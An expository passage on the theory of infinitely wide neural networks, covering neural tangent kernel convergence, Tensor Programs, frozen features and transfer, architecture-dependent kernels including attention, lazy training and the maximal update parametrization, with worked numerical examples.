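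If every eigenvalue is positive, all the errors go to zero and the network fits the labels perfectly, whatever they are. Jacot and colleagues proved this positivity for different inputs of equal length, provided that the network has at least one hidden layer and φ is not a polynomial. At the end of training, the output at a new input x is

(kernel regression from the labels) + f₀(x) − (kernel regression from the initial outputs),

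with the NTK as the kernel in both regressions. The last two terms are what remains of the random start. They vanish at the training inputs and average to zero elsewhere, so the mean over many random starts is plain kernel regression.

Finite networks followed the theory reasonably well in small experiments. Jacot and colleagues trained networks with four layers of weights for 200 steps and compared the kernel before and after. At width 500 the kernel grew noticeably, while at width 10,000 it hardly changed. When they fitted four points on a circle, even networks of width 50 ended with a spread of outputs close to the predicted one. They also set up a task in which the error consisted of a single eigenvector, so that an infinitely wide network would approach its target in a straight line. Among networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the wider ones strayed less from the line. Unexpectedly,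 the narrower ones converged faster. The growth of their kernels may explain this, because multiplying the kernel by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by that constant.

### Gradients for any architecture

The proof by Jacot and colleagues sends the layer widths to infinity one at a time, in order. This doesn't work for a recurrent network, which has only one width. *Tensor Programs II* (Yang, 2020) replaced the layer-by-layer argument with one that expresses the network's computation as a program, as Yang had done for the Gaussian process result.

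The program now has to compute gradients as well as outputs. Backpropagation, the standard method, works down through the network from the output, computing how strongly the output depends on each neuron. Wherever the forward computation multiplies by a matrix W, the backward one multiplies by its transpose Wᵀ, so Yang added transposes to the language NETSOR and called the result NETSOR⊤.

If the network uses a matrix W once, W's contribution to the NTK is a product of two averages over neurons. The first is the average product of the two inputs' activations entering W. The second is the average product of their backward signals at W's output, rescaled so that their coordinates are of order 1. If the network uses W several times, the contribution is a sum of such products over all pairs of uses. So the kernel converges if these averages do, and a Master Theorem for NETSOR⊤ gives their limits.

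Before this work, researchers had usually calculated such averages as if Wᵀ in the backward pass were a fresh random matrix, independent of W. This assumption is false, but the results agreed with simulations. Yang explained why this happens when the readout weights have mean zero, are independent of all other weights and appear only at the output. Under these conditions, every term that arises from the dependence between W and Wᵀ contains a readout weight that is not multiplied by itself, so the term is zero on average.

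Yang also gave an example, a network with two hidden layers, in which the condition fails. The lower layer's activations all equal 1, the upper layer squares its inputs, and the output is the average of the upper layer, with no random readout. The backward signal at the lower layer is 2WᵀW times a vector of ones. Its coordinates have mean 2, but the independence assumption gives 0. With a random readout in place of the average, the true mean is 0 and the assumption is safe.

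Under this condition, *Tensor Programs II* proves that the NTK at initialization converges with probability 1 for any finite set of inputs and any architecture the language can express. The derivatives of the nonlinearities must grow no faster than a polynomial, so ReLU qualifies. Attention and some other components require a small extension of the language that adds averages over a vector.

### Why W and its transpose cannot be independent during training

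The result in *Tensor Programs II* covers only networks at initialization. *Tensor Programs IIb* (Yang and Littwin, 2021) extended it to training, where treating W and Wᵀ as independent gives wrong answers even with a random readout.

In a network with two hidden layers, a matrix W connects the lower layer to the upper one. Ignoring the slopes of φ, a gradient step on the input weights changes the lower layer's activations in proportion to Wᵀq, where q is the backward signal at the upper layer. The next forward pass multiplies this change by W, so the upper layer receives a term proportional to WWᵀq.

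If the entries of W are independent with mean zero and variance 1/n, coordinate i of this vector is

qᵢ × (Wᵢ₁² + … + Wᵢₙ²) + (the sum, over all j other than i, of qⱼ × (Wᵢ₁Wⱼ₁ + … + WᵢₙWⱼₙ)).

The first bracket adds n squares with mean 1/n, so by the law of large numbers it approaches 1. Every product in the remaining sum has mean zero, and by the central limit theorem the sum approaches a Gaussian whose variance is the average squared coordinate of q. In a wide network, then,

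WWᵀq ≈ q + Gaussian noise.

Replacing Wᵀ with an independent matrix would leave only the noise. The difference is hard to see in a single coordinate. If the width n is 10,000 and every coordinate of q is 1, the coordinates of WWᵀq scatter around 1 with standard deviation 1, so the noise is as large as the signal. But the output depends on an average over all the neurons, weighted by the backward signal. The average of q times WWᵀq is close to 1, whereas with an independent matrix it would be around 0.01 in size and would vanish as the width grew.

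The independence assumption omits the effect on the output of training the layers below W. It keeps the term from training W itself, because in Yang and Littwin's equations that term does not involve the product WWᵀ. The network would therefore still learn under the assumption, but with the wrong kernel. Yang and Littwin describe the error as larger, writing that the output would not move from its initial value at all.

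Their proof has three steps:

1. Write the entire training run as one program, with every forward pass, backward pass and update. The activations change by amounts of order 1/√n, so the program stores those changes multiplied by √n, which keeps their coordinates at order 1. The updates need no new random matrices, since a gradient step adds to W only products of vectors that the program has already computed.
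2. Apply a stronger Master Theorem, from *Tensor Programs III*, which allows W and Wᵀ to interact freely. Under its rules a product such as Ws is a Gaussian part plus a correction. In the example above, the correction is q.
3. Show that the resulting change in the output equals the NTK formula.

For the last step, Yang and Littwin split each gradient into the routes that a signal can take through the program. The NTK multiplies the routes for one input by those for the other. A pair of routes contributes in the limit only if both pass through the same matrices in the same order. Other pairs vanish for the same reason that a product of independent, mean-zero Gaussians averages to zero unless each appears an even number of times. The remaining pairs add up to the kernel from *Tensor Programs II*.

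The theorem covers stochastic gradient descent in discrete steps. It assumes the NTK parametrization, in which every trainable weight is initialized from a Gaussian with variance 1, each hidden matrix and the readout are multiplied by 1/√n, and the learning rate does not change with n. Architecture, data and the number of steps stay fixed as n grows. Other batch sizes and learning-rate schedules require only small changes. Momentum and weight decay also have computable limits, but with them the kernel generally changes from step to step.

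### Ten thousand small changes

The theorems describe infinitely wide networks that can fit any labels while a linear approximation to the network remains exact. Such an approximation is normally good only while the weights barely move. These networks can still learn because they have so many weights that tiny changes to each add up to the change in output needed to fit the labels.

In the one-hidden-layer network with n = 10,000, the output is the sum of all vᵢzᵢ divided by 100. The readout weights vᵢ have variance 1, so after the division each neuron's effective weight in the output is about 1/100. This example uses one training input of length 1, η = 1, and an output 1 below the label, so χ = −1.

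The gradient for a hidden neuron contains the same factor vᵢ/100, because the neuron affects the output only through its readout weight. The step therefore changes the neuron's activation by vᵢ/100 times the slope of φ, or about 1/100. To get the effect on the output, we multiply this change by the effective readout weight, vᵢ/100, and again by the slope, which gives vᵢ²/10,000 times the slope squared. Neurons with positive readout weights go up and those with negative readout weights go down, so each change raises the output. Ten thousand contributions of about 1/10,000 add up to a change of order 1. With ReLU, half the neurons are inactive for the given input and contribute nothing, so the precise figure is 0.5.

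Training the readout changes each vᵢ by zᵢ/100, which raises the output by zᵢ²/10,000, and these terms also sum to 0.5. The two layers' contributions total 1, which matches the value NTK(x, x) = 1 calculated earlier, and the output reaches its label in a single step. The changed readout weights acting on the changed activations add one more term. Even if all its parts had the same sign, it would come to only 10,000 × (1/100)³ = 1/100. This term is the only interaction between the two layers' learning, and it disappears as the width grows.

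The table repeats the calculation for the hidden layer at other widths. The last column shows how much the same activation changes would typically change the output of a new, unrelated set of readout weights.

| Width n | Typical change in an active neuron | Change in output through the network's own readout | Typical size of the change through an unrelated readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
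| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0007 |

At width 10,000, the activations form a vector of length about 71. The step moves this vector by about 0.71, which turns it by roughly half a degree. The network's own readout is sensitive to exactly this direction, but almost any other measurement of the representation would show virtually no change.

In deeper networks the individual weights move even less. Atanasov and colleagues give the change in a single entry of a hidden matrix as 1/n, which here is 1/10,000 for a weight of order 1. A neuron in the next layer multiplies 10,000 such changes by activations and adds the results. The changes are correlated with the activations, so the products mostly add instead of cancelling, and the multiplier then divides their sum by 100. The neuron's input therefore moves by about 1/100, as in the shallow network.

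### The frozen feature kernel

The feature kernel compares the representations of two inputs, so it would register any reorganization of the hidden layer, such as inputs from the same class moving closer together. Let Δz and Δz′ be the changes in the activations for x and x′ after some number of training steps. The feature kernel then changes by

(1/n) [Δz·z′ + z·Δz′ + Δz·Δz′].

At width 10,000, each dot product has 10,000 terms. In the first two dot products, each term is about 1/100 in size, so after division by n neither dot product can contribute more than about 1/100. The third contributes about 1/10,000. All three contributions vanish as n grows, and Yang and Hu prove that, in the limit, the feature kernel after any fixed number of steps is the same as at initialization.

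The actual change in the first step is much smaller than the bound. The change in a neuron has the same sign as its readout weight, and that sign is unrelated to the neuron's activation, so most of the terms cancel. In the example, the feature kernel of the training input with itself starts near 0.5 and shifts by only about 0.0001, while the output moves by 1.

The same count explains why the NTK is frozen. The kernel consists of averages of activations, slopes and squared readout weights, each of which moves by about 1/100 per step. The averages therefore change by at most that order, so the kernel barely changes from one step to the next. Over a fixed number of steps, the total drift still goes to zero as the width grows. This argument would not be enough if the number of steps grew with the width.

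Jacot and colleagues write that the collective change in the activations "allows the parameters of the lower layers to learn". This is correct in the sense they intend, since the lower layers' weights adjust to the labels and account for part of the fit. But the adjusted weights act as extra coefficients in a linear model with fixed inputs. Yang and Hu use "feature learning" more narrowly, to mean a change in the last hidden layer's activations that does not vanish with width, and by that definition the NTK limit has no feature learning.

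### What this means for pretraining

Many practical systems depend on transfer, in which developers first train a network on a large general data set (pretraining) and then adapt it to a task with fewer examples. They often replace the readout, since the new task has different outputs, and keep the pretrained hidden layers. This is worthwhile if pretraining has left useful features in those layers.

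The simplest version of transfer learning keeps the pretrained hidden layers fixed and trains only a new linear readout. The readout's predictions depend on the inputs only through the feature kernel. In the NTK limit, pretraining doesn't change that kernel, so a randomly initialized network would do just as well.

Fine-tuning the whole network might seem to offer a way out. The hidden weights did change during pretraining, after all, and further training could build on those changes. Yang and Hu prove that it does not help. Their theorem compares two networks:

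- The first trains on data set A for T steps. It then loses its readout, receives one or more new layers with random weights, and trains on data set B for t steps.
- The second skips the training on A and is otherwise the same.

As the width goes to infinity, the difference between their outputs goes to zero with probability 1, for every input and any fixed T and t. This holds whether the training on B adjusts all the weights or only the new ones.

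The last column of the table above shows the main reason. Pretraining changed the activations in a way that strongly affected the output, but only through the readout weights the change was aligned with. When those weights are replaced, the new ones are unrelated to the change, so its effects through them nearly cancel. At width 10,000, a shift that moved the old output by 0.5 moves the new one by around 0.007. The kernel that governs fine-tuning is also the same in both networks, because it consists of averages that pretraining did not alter. So both networks start from nearly the same function and follow the same update rule.

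The theorem applies to fully connected networks whose scaling leads to a fixed kernel, as the NTK parametrization does. The new layers must follow a compatible scaling that keeps activations and outputs from blowing up, and the length of each training phase must stay fixed as the width grows. Yang and Hu state their main results for tanh and a smooth approximation to ReLU, but expect them to hold more generally.

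Yang and Hu call the absence of learned features "a fatal weakness" if NTK theory is meant to describe the networks people use. The criticism is fair for transfer learning. Pretrained image and language models are useful because their hidden layers carry over to new tasks, and a theory in which nothing carries over cannot explain that. Very wide networks with a different scaling may behave differently, because the counting above relied on the NTK scaling at each step.

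The theorem also does not cover networks that keep their pretrained readout, as in some methods that prepare a network to adapt quickly to many related tasks. Keeping the readout preserves its alignment with the activations, as well as the pretrained outputs. Adaptation then starts from those outputs instead of random ones, but it still uses the kernel the network had before pretraining.

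## What "any architecture" covers and what still differs

The Gaussian process and NTK theorems hold for nearly every standard design, so it is tempting to call the behavior of wide networks "architecture-independent". The phrase can mean that every architecture has the same kind of limit, namely a Gaussian process at the start and a fixed-kernel model during training. That is true, with conditions. It can also mean that every architecture has the same limit, so that wide networks of different designs make the same predictions. That is false, because the kernel depends on the design. (Whether trained networks of different designs come to represent inputs alike is a separate question, and neither claim settles it.)

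### One skip connection

A skip connection, the kind of shortcut used in residual networks, adds a layer's input to its output.

Take again two perpendicular inputs of length 1, with ReLU and σ² = 2, so that the sums h and h′ in the first hidden layer have variance 1 and covariance 0. A plain second layer computes Wφ(h), which keeps the variance at 1 and raises the covariance to 0.318. With a skip connection, the layer computes h + Wφ(h) instead. The matrix W is new and has mean zero, so the two parts are uncorrelated. Their variances add, and so do their covariances:

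correlation = (0 + 0.318) / (1 + 1) = 0.159.

Both networks become Gaussian processes as they widen, and the same theorem proves it. But suppose a linear readout follows directly and x has label 1. The plain network then predicts 0.318 for x′ on average, and the network with the skip connection predicts 0.159. The gap persists as we add more layers of the same type:

| Layers after the first | Correlation, plain | Correlation, with skip connections |
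|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.159 |
| 2 | 0.494 | 0.281 |
| 3 | 0.605 | 0.376 |
| 4 | 0.681 | 0.452 |

Architectures with different kernels can still learn the same set of functions. Belfer, Geifman and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral Analysis of the Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Residual Networks*, compared the NTKs of fully connected ReLU networks with and without skip connections, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. The eigenvectors of both kernels are waves on the sphere, and the eigenvalue of a wave with frequency k falls like k^(−d). In ten dimensions, doubling the frequency therefore divides the eigenvalue by about 1,000. Both kinds of network fit slowly varying functions first and have trouble with the same rapidly varying ones. *A Kernel Perspective of Skip Connections in Convolutional Networks* (2022) reports the same agreement for convolutional networks, where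 the eigenvalues with skip connections are weighted sums of those of plain networks of different depths.

Skip connections can change the effect of depth. Suppose each layer computes h + αWφ(h), where the number α scales the new part, and two inputs are one degree apart. With one hidden layer, the NTK gives them a similarity of 0.997, on a scale where identical inputs score 1. By Belfer and colleagues' formula for small angles, 50 residual layers with α = 1/50 leave the similarity at 0.997, while 50 layers with α = 1 lower it to about 0.93. A kernel that drops this steeply is "spiky", and a training example then has a special influence only on its closest neighbors. The kernels of plain fully connected networks also become spiky with depth. In experiments on image collections and other data sets, Belfer and colleagues found that spiky kernels classified less accurately. If α shrinks like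 one over the depth, the kernel keeps its shape, but infinitely many layers then give the same kernel as a single hidden layer.

### Convolution and pooling

A convolutional layer applies the same weights to every small patch of an image. A pooling layer then combines the results from different positions, for example by averaging them. Both have a much larger effect on the kernel than a skip connection does.

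Consider an "image" of four pixels in a ring, x = (1, 1, −1, −1), and a network with one hidden ReLU layer. A fully connected network compares whole images. A convolutional network without pooling compares each patch with the patch at the same position in the other image and averages the scores. If the network averages its activations over all positions, the kernel compares every patch in one image with every patch in the other. With patches of two neighboring pixels, and scores rescaled so that each image has similarity 1 with itself, the NNGP kernels are:

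| Architecture | x and a copy shifted by two pixels | x and (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0 | 0.318 |
| Convolution, no pooling | 0 | 0.409 |
| Convolution, pooling over all positions | 1 | 0.640 |

A network that pools over all positions treats an image and its shifted copy as identical, while the other two networks treat them as completely dissimilar.

Misiakiewicz and Mei (2021), in *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods*, worked out how many examples each of these kernels needs. Their images are random strings of d pixels, each 1 or −1, and their patches have q pixels. The target is a polynomial of degree ℓ whose terms each involve pixels from a single patch, and it does not change when the image shifts. For ℓ = 3, it could be the product of three neighboring pixels, summed over all positions. The last column below uses d = 1,000 and q =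 10 and omits constant factors.

| Kernel | Examples needed | For ℓ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | d^ℓ | 1,000,000,000 |
| Patches as large as the image, pooling over all positions | d^(ℓ−1) | 1,000,000 |
| Convolution, no pooling | d·q^(ℓ−1) | 100,000 |
| Convolution, pooling over 10 positions | d·q^(ℓ−1)/10 | 10,000 |
| Convolution, pooling over all positions | q^(ℓ−1) | 100 |

A one-layer convolutional kernel, however, can fit only sums of functions of single patches. It cannot learn a label that depends on the product of two distant pixels, no matter how many examples it is trained on. With pooling over all positions, it also cannot learn anything that depends on where a pattern appears. The fully connected kernel can fit any function given enough examples, but in high dimensions it may need far more than are available.

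Extra layers relax the restriction, because a second convolution can combine information from several patches. *Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models* (2021) shows that several layers of convolution and pooling can be crucial for learning some functions efficiently, even with a fixed kernel. Depth therefore helps convolutional kernels in a way that it does not help fully connected kernels on the sphere.

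The differences are also large on real images. *Infinite attention* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) compared Gaussian processes on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. These were all infinite-width limits of networks built from stacks of convolutional layers, and they differed in how the network combined the positions at the end. Accuracy was 65.5% without pooling, 77.9% with averaging over all positions and 80.7% with an attention layer that had a skip connection.

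### Universality in physics

Yang and Littwin call a statement "architecturally universal" if it holds for any reasonable architecture. Physicists use "universality" in a stronger sense, to mean that systems with very different microscopic details follow the same large-scale law. For example, as a fluid such as water approaches its critical point, the difference in density between liquid and vapor shrinks to zero as a power of the remaining temperature gap, with an exponent of about 0.33. The magnetization of certain magnets shrinks to zero with the same exponent near the temperature at which they stop being magnetic, although their atoms have little in common with water molecules.

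In the infinite-width limit, details of the weights' distribution beyond its mean and variance have no effect. The architecture still matters because it shapes the kernel, which determines every prediction.

Critical exponents depend on a few broad properties of a material, such as its symmetries and number of dimensions. Pooling over all positions likewise gives the kernel a symmetry, since shifting an image leaves its scores unchanged. But a few such properties do not determine the kernel, which can take a different value for every pair of inputs.

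### What counts as a reasonable architecture

Yang and Littwin make "reasonable" precise by taking it to mean that one can write the network as a tensor program. Most of the standard components are easy to write in this form, as Yang showed:

| Component | How to write it |
|---|---|
| Skip connection | Add an earlier vector to a later one |
| Convolution | Use one matrix for each offset within a patch, and reuse it at every position |
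| Pooling | Take the average or maximum of a neuron's values at different positions |
| Gates in recurrent networks | Multiply two vectors coordinate by coordinate |
| Batch normalization | Rescale each neuron using its values across a batch of examples |
| Layer normalization | Rescale a vector using its own mean and standard deviation, which become constants as n grows |

Programs can be joined end to end, so any combination of these parts also qualifies. This makes the class broad, and a new design built from familiar parts usually needs no new proof. Yang and Littwin expect the class to include future architectures too.

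The architecture must still follow rules that treat all the neurons in a layer alike. Every operation other than a matrix multiplication must be either an average over neurons or the same function applied to each one. Max pooling qualifies because it compares one neuron's values at several positions. An operation that sorted a layer's n neurons by size, or kept only the largest, would not qualify.

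The nonlinearities and the random weights must also meet certain conditions. The two main theorems allow different nonlinearities. For example, the exponential function meets the growth condition of the Gaussian process theorem but not the stricter, polynomial growth condition of the training theorem.

Finally, the hidden widths have to grow. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* defines a hidden width as any dimension that the program creates by one matrix multiplication and later sums over. In attention, this includes the length of vectors that appear only inside a dot product. These widths can differ, and Yang and Littwin's result extends to widths that grow in a fixed ratio. Everything else stays fixed, including the depth, the length of the text and the batch size, so the theorems don't cover a network with as many layers as neurons per layer.

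### Attention with the usual scaling

Transformers are the most important test of these conditions. They process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and attention is the step in which tokens exchange information. An attention layer multiplies each token's activations by three matrices to get three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The score between token i and token j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, usually divided by √n. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the token's output is the weighted average of all the values. Each set of three matrices makes up a head, and transformers run several heads in parallel and combine their outputs.

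Yang's Gaussian process theorem covers attention, but only with scores divided by n. The convergence rate in *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* has the same restriction. At the start of training, queries and keys come from independent matrices, so their dot products are typically of size √n. Dividing by n makes the score go to zero as n grows, while dividing by √n leaves a random number of order 1 at any width.

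In a fully connected network, this kind of randomness averages out over the n neurons of the next layer. In an attention layer it can't, because the number of scores depends on the number of tokens, which stays fixed as the network widens, and all n coordinates of a token's output use the same attention weights.

For example, take two tokens with uncorrelated activations, and let the scores and values have variance 1. Each coordinate of the first token's output is

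a·v₁ + (1 − a)·v₂,

where a is the weight that the token gives to itself. For a given a, this is Gaussian with variance a² + (1 − a)².

| Difference between the token's two scores | Weight a | Variance of every output coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

A new draw of the query and key matrices changes the variance of all the coordinates together, so over many draws the output is a mixture of Gaussians and is not Gaussian. The departure is mild in this small example, where the average fourth power of the output is about 4% larger than for a Gaussian of the same variance, but widening the network does not reduce it.

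Hron and colleagues identified this problem in 2020. They plotted the output of a single-head layer of width 1,000, and the distribution was clearly not Gaussian. They also explained why existing proofs fail. Yang's argument, for example, works only if the covariance of the outputs, given the earlier layers, approaches a constant, but with random scores it approaches a random quantity.

Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025), in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, then found the limit for any fixed number of heads. They extended the tensor program technique to dot products divided by √n and proved two things about a wide attention layer with random weights:

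- The scores converge to jointly Gaussian random variables. Scores in different heads are independent. Within a head, and with weights of variance 1/n, the covariance of the score between tokens i and j with the score between tokens k and l is the similarity of i and k times the similarity of j and l.
- The values are independent of the scores in the limit, even though the layer computes both from the same tokens. The outputs are therefore Gaussian once the scores are known, and not otherwise.

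*Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (2026) uses the same covariance for the scores of infinitely wide transformers.

Sakai and colleagues checked the theorem by simulation, with four tokens, two heads and widths from 16 to 1,024. The output distribution moved steadily closer to the predicted one as the width grew. The prediction also held in a more realistic setup that the theorem does not cover, where each head uses vectors of length 64 while the width and the number of heads increase together.

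This removes the single fixed kernel, though attention remains tractable. The layers above an attention layer receive similarities that depend on the scores, so each draw of the scores gives a different kernel. The theorem also covers only one attention layer before training. Sakai and colleagues describe deeper networks and training as open challenges, so the results for other architectures do not yet have a counterpart for standard transformers with a fixed number of heads.

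### Two ways to get a Gaussian back

One remedy, from Yang, is to divide the scores by n. If the query and key matrices are independent, all the scores then go to zero and every token gives equal weight to every token. In the example above, a is then exactly 0.5. Hron and colleagues point out that such a layer only averages over positions, like a pooling layer, so it has a Gaussian limit but can no longer give some tokens more weight than others, which is the purpose of attention.

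Starting with identical query and key matrices avoids this. In the example, the first token then scores 1 with itself and 0 with the other token, which gives a = 0.73. But the weights are still constants, and Hron and colleagues proved that no set of constant weights can reproduce the kernel of a convolutional layer for all inputs. A convolution handles each offset within a patch separately. Many heads could imitate this if each attended to a different offset, but constant weights give every head the same pattern, which blends the offsets. With √n scaling and many heads, a suitable distribution of scores can reproduce the kernel.

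Dividing by n can still make sense. Yang notes that √n is appropriate only if the products of query and key coordinates average to zero. Otherwise, the dot product grows like n, and dividing it by √n lets the scores grow without bound.

The other remedy keeps √n and lets the number of heads go to infinity. Each head has its own random scores, so adding the heads and dividing by the square root of their number averages out the fluctuations in variance. In the two-token example, the variance is 0.64 on average, and its spread shrinks as follows:

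| Heads | Standard deviation of the variance between draws |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.127 |
| 8, as in the original transformer | 0.045 |
| 96, as in GPT-3 | 0.013 |

Hron and colleagues proved that the limit is a Gaussian process and derived its NTK. Sakai and colleagues object that real transformers have between 1 and 128 heads, far fewer than their width, so a limit with infinitely many heads may not describe them. Judging from the table, the objection seems strong for a few heads and weaker for a hundred, at least for a single layer before training. A more basic loss is that no single head matters in the limit, for the same reason that no single neuron matters in Neal's limit.

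The kernel is also hard to compute, because it contains an average over softmax weights that has no closed form. Hron and colleagues therefore removed the softmax and used the raw scores as weights. Removing softmax does not necessarily hurt performance. In their tests of ordinary finite networks on CIFAR-10, softmax did clearly worse than the alternatives when layer normalization followed the attention layer.

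### Bottlenecks and heavy tails

A narrow layer between wide ones causes a similar problem. Suppose one hidden layer keeps a fixed width m while all the others grow. Given that layer's m activations, the wide layers above it behave like a Gaussian process. But the activations remain random, and there are too few of them to average out.

In the earlier ReLU example, the output's variance given a hidden layer of width n had a standard deviation of √(5/n). With a bottleneck of width m, m replaces n, so the standard deviation is 0.71 for m = 10 and 0.22 for m = 100, however wide the other layers are. The whole network behaves like one random function applied to the values of another, as in the deep Gaussian processes that Pleiss and Cunningham studied. A bottleneck therefore allows the data to favor some hidden representations over others, which the purely wide limit does not.

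The heavy-tailed weights that Neal proposed are another exception. If the readout weights follow a Cauchy distribution, for example, a sum of n of them grows like n instead of √n. Lee and colleagues describe earlier proofs that fully connected networks with heavy-tailed weights converge to stable processes, a family in which only Gaussian processes have finite variance. Later work extended this to deep convolutional networks. As of Lee and colleagues' 2021 paper, the proofs covered only those architectures.

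## How scaling decides whether features are learned

Under the √n scaling, networks of nearly every design stop changing their hidden representations as they get wider. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, traced this effect to the scale of the output rather than to width itself. If we multiply a model's output by a large enough number, gradient descent trains the model as if it were linear in its weights, however many neurons it has. They called this lazy training.

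### Lazy training at any width

A model with a single weight w shows the effect. Its output is α(w² − 1), where α is a fixed factor, and training starts from w = 1, where the output is 0. If the label is 1, training has to raise w to √(1 + 1/α). Approximating the output by its tangent line at w = 1 gives w = 1 + 1/(2α) instead.

| Output factor α | Weight after training | Straight-line prediction | Change in the output's slope |
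|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.414 | 1.500 | 41% |
| 10 | 1.0488 | 1.0500 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 1.00499 | 1.00500 | 0.5% |

Multiplying a model's output by a large factor α makes the output very sensitive to the weights. The weights then need to move only slightly during training, and over such a small change the output is nearly linear in them. Chizat and colleagues proved this for any smooth model whose output starts at zero. If the loss is divided by α² to keep the speed of training comparable, then over a fixed training time the weights move by O(1/α) and stay within O(1/α²) of the path they would follow under the linear approximation. The theorem does not depend on the number of neurons.

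The condition on the starting output is necessary. If a model's output started at 0.5, scaling it by 100 would put it 49 above a label of 1, and the weights would have to move far to correct the error. In some experiments, Chizat and colleagues therefore paired every neuron with another that had the same input weights and the opposite readout weight, so that their contributions cancelled at the start.

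Simon and colleagues used a student network of 200 neurons to repeat an earlier teacher-student experiment that illustrates lazy training. The teacher is a fixed network with three hidden ReLU neurons that labels points in a plane. The student is trained to reproduce these labels, and its output is α times the average of its neurons' contributions. Each student neuron has two input weights, which can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. With α = 0.1, the arrows grow and turn until they cluster around the directions of the teacher's neurons. With α = 30, they hardly move, although the loss still falls.

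Dividing a sum of n terms by √n is the same as multiplying their average by √n, so the √n scaling acts as a large output factor α = √n, which is about 14 for 200 neurons and 100 for 10,000. For networks with one hidden layer, Chizat and colleagues show that a measure of how far training departs from being linear is at most of order 1/√n + 1/α. Under the √n scaling, both terms go to zero as the network widens, but the second term does not shrink if α stays fixed.

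Their experiments support this. With 100-dimensional inputs and a three-neuron teacher, the student's test error rose as the network got wider when they divided the output by √n, but stayed near zero when they divided by n. They also trained a convolutional network with eight times the usual number of channels on CIFAR-10. At that same width, it reached 89.7% accuracy when trained in the ordinary way and 61.7% when they multiplied its output by ten million.

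### Counting powers of n

A deep network offers more choices than a single output factor, because each layer can have its own scaling. Yang and Hu describe the choices with what they call abc-parametrizations. Each layer's weights are n^(−a) × w, where w stands for the numbers that training adjusts. The starting values of w have standard deviation n^(−b), and the learning rate is η n^(−c). The exponents a and b can differ from layer to layer. Three scalings look like this, with a and b in each cell:

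| Scaling | Input layer | Hidden matrices | Readout | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTK | 0, 0 | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 | 0 |
| Standard, learning rate 1/n | 0, 0 | 0, 1/2 | 0, 1/2 | 1 |
| Maximal update (μP) | −1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |

The PyTorch software library uses the standard parametrization by default, except that it does not shrink the learning rate as width grows. Yang and Hu proposed μP. The sum a + b sets the initial size of the weights, and a also affects how much a gradient step changes them.

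These exponents determine a single number r, defined so that training moves the last hidden layer's activations by about n^(−r). To find it, take one gradient step on a layer's weights and follow the effect on that layer's sums. The change is a product of four factors:

- the learning rate, n^(−c);
- the layer's multiplier twice, n^(−2a), because it appears in the gradient and again when the network next uses the weights;
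- the backward signal, which is as large as the readout's weights, n^(−p);
- the number of correlated terms the layer adds up, which is n for a hidden matrix and a fixed number for the input layer.

A hidden matrix therefore moves its layer by n to the power −(p + c + 2a − 1), and the input layer moves by n to the power −(p + c + 2a). The smallest of these exponents is r, since movement in one layer carries over to the layers above. As for p, the readout's initial weights have size n^(−(a+b)) and training adds changes of size n^(−(2a+c)), with the readout's own a and b. The larger of the two decides. For a network with at least two hidden layers:

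| Scaling | p | Exponent for hidden matrices | Exponent for input layer | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTK | 1/2 | 1/2 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 1/2 | 1/2 + 0 + 0 = 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Standard, learning rate 1/n | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 1/2 | 1/2 + 1 + 0 = 3/2 | 1/2 |
| μP | 1 | 1 + 0 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 0 |

At width 10,000, activations move by about 1/100 when r = 1/2, whereas when r = 0 they move by an amount of order 1 at any width.

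The difference comes from the size of the readout weights, n^(−p). Under gradient descent, the activations move in the direction to which the readout is sensitive. If they move by n^(−r), each of the n neurons changes the output by n^(−p−r), and together they change it by n^(1−p−r). The output therefore stays bounded only if p + r is at least 1. The NTK and standard scalings have p = 1/2, so r must be at least 1/2, and any larger movement of the features would make the output grow without bound as n increases. μP has p = 1, so r can be 0, which means the features can move by an amount that doesn't shrink with width.

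Raising the learning rate in the standard parametrization does not solve this problem. Yang and Hu show that in a linear network of width n with two hidden layers, one step on the middle matrix with learning rate n^(−c) changes the output by order n^(1−c). At width 10,000 and learning rate 0.01, that change is of order 100. They also trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10, using squared loss. The largest usable learning rate fell like 1/n under the standard parametrization and stayed constant under μP. The choice of squared loss matters for this result.

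Two changes turn the standard parametrization into the maximal update parametrization (μP). The first is to divide the output by a further √n and keep the learning rate constant as the width n grows, which lets the hidden matrices learn features. The input layer would still move by only 1/n, so Yang and Hu also multiply its gradient by n. They prove that μP is the only stable abc-parametrization in which every layer's update and the readout's initial weights have as large an effect as stability allows.

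### One gradient step under μP

For networks with one hidden layer, μP is equivalent to mean-field scaling, which several groups had been studying since about 2018. Mean-field scaling divides the output by n instead of √n and multiplies the learning rate by n.

The earlier example has 10,000 ReLU neurons, weights of variance 1, one training input of length 1 and an output that starts 1 below its label. Under the mean-field scaling, each neuron's weight in the output is about 1/10,000. The gradient for a neuron's input weights contains the same factor, but the learning rate of 10,000 cancels it, so the activation of an active neuron changes by about 1. Ten thousand contributions of about 1/10,000 × 1, all of the same sign, add up to a change of order 1 in the output.

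| | Divide by √n, learning rate 1 | Divide by n, learning rate 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of one neuron in the output | about 1/100 | about 1/10,000 |
| Change in an active neuron | about 1/100 | about 1 |
| Rise in the output | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Feature kernel of the input with itself | 0.50 before, 0.50 after | 0.50 before, 0.91 after |

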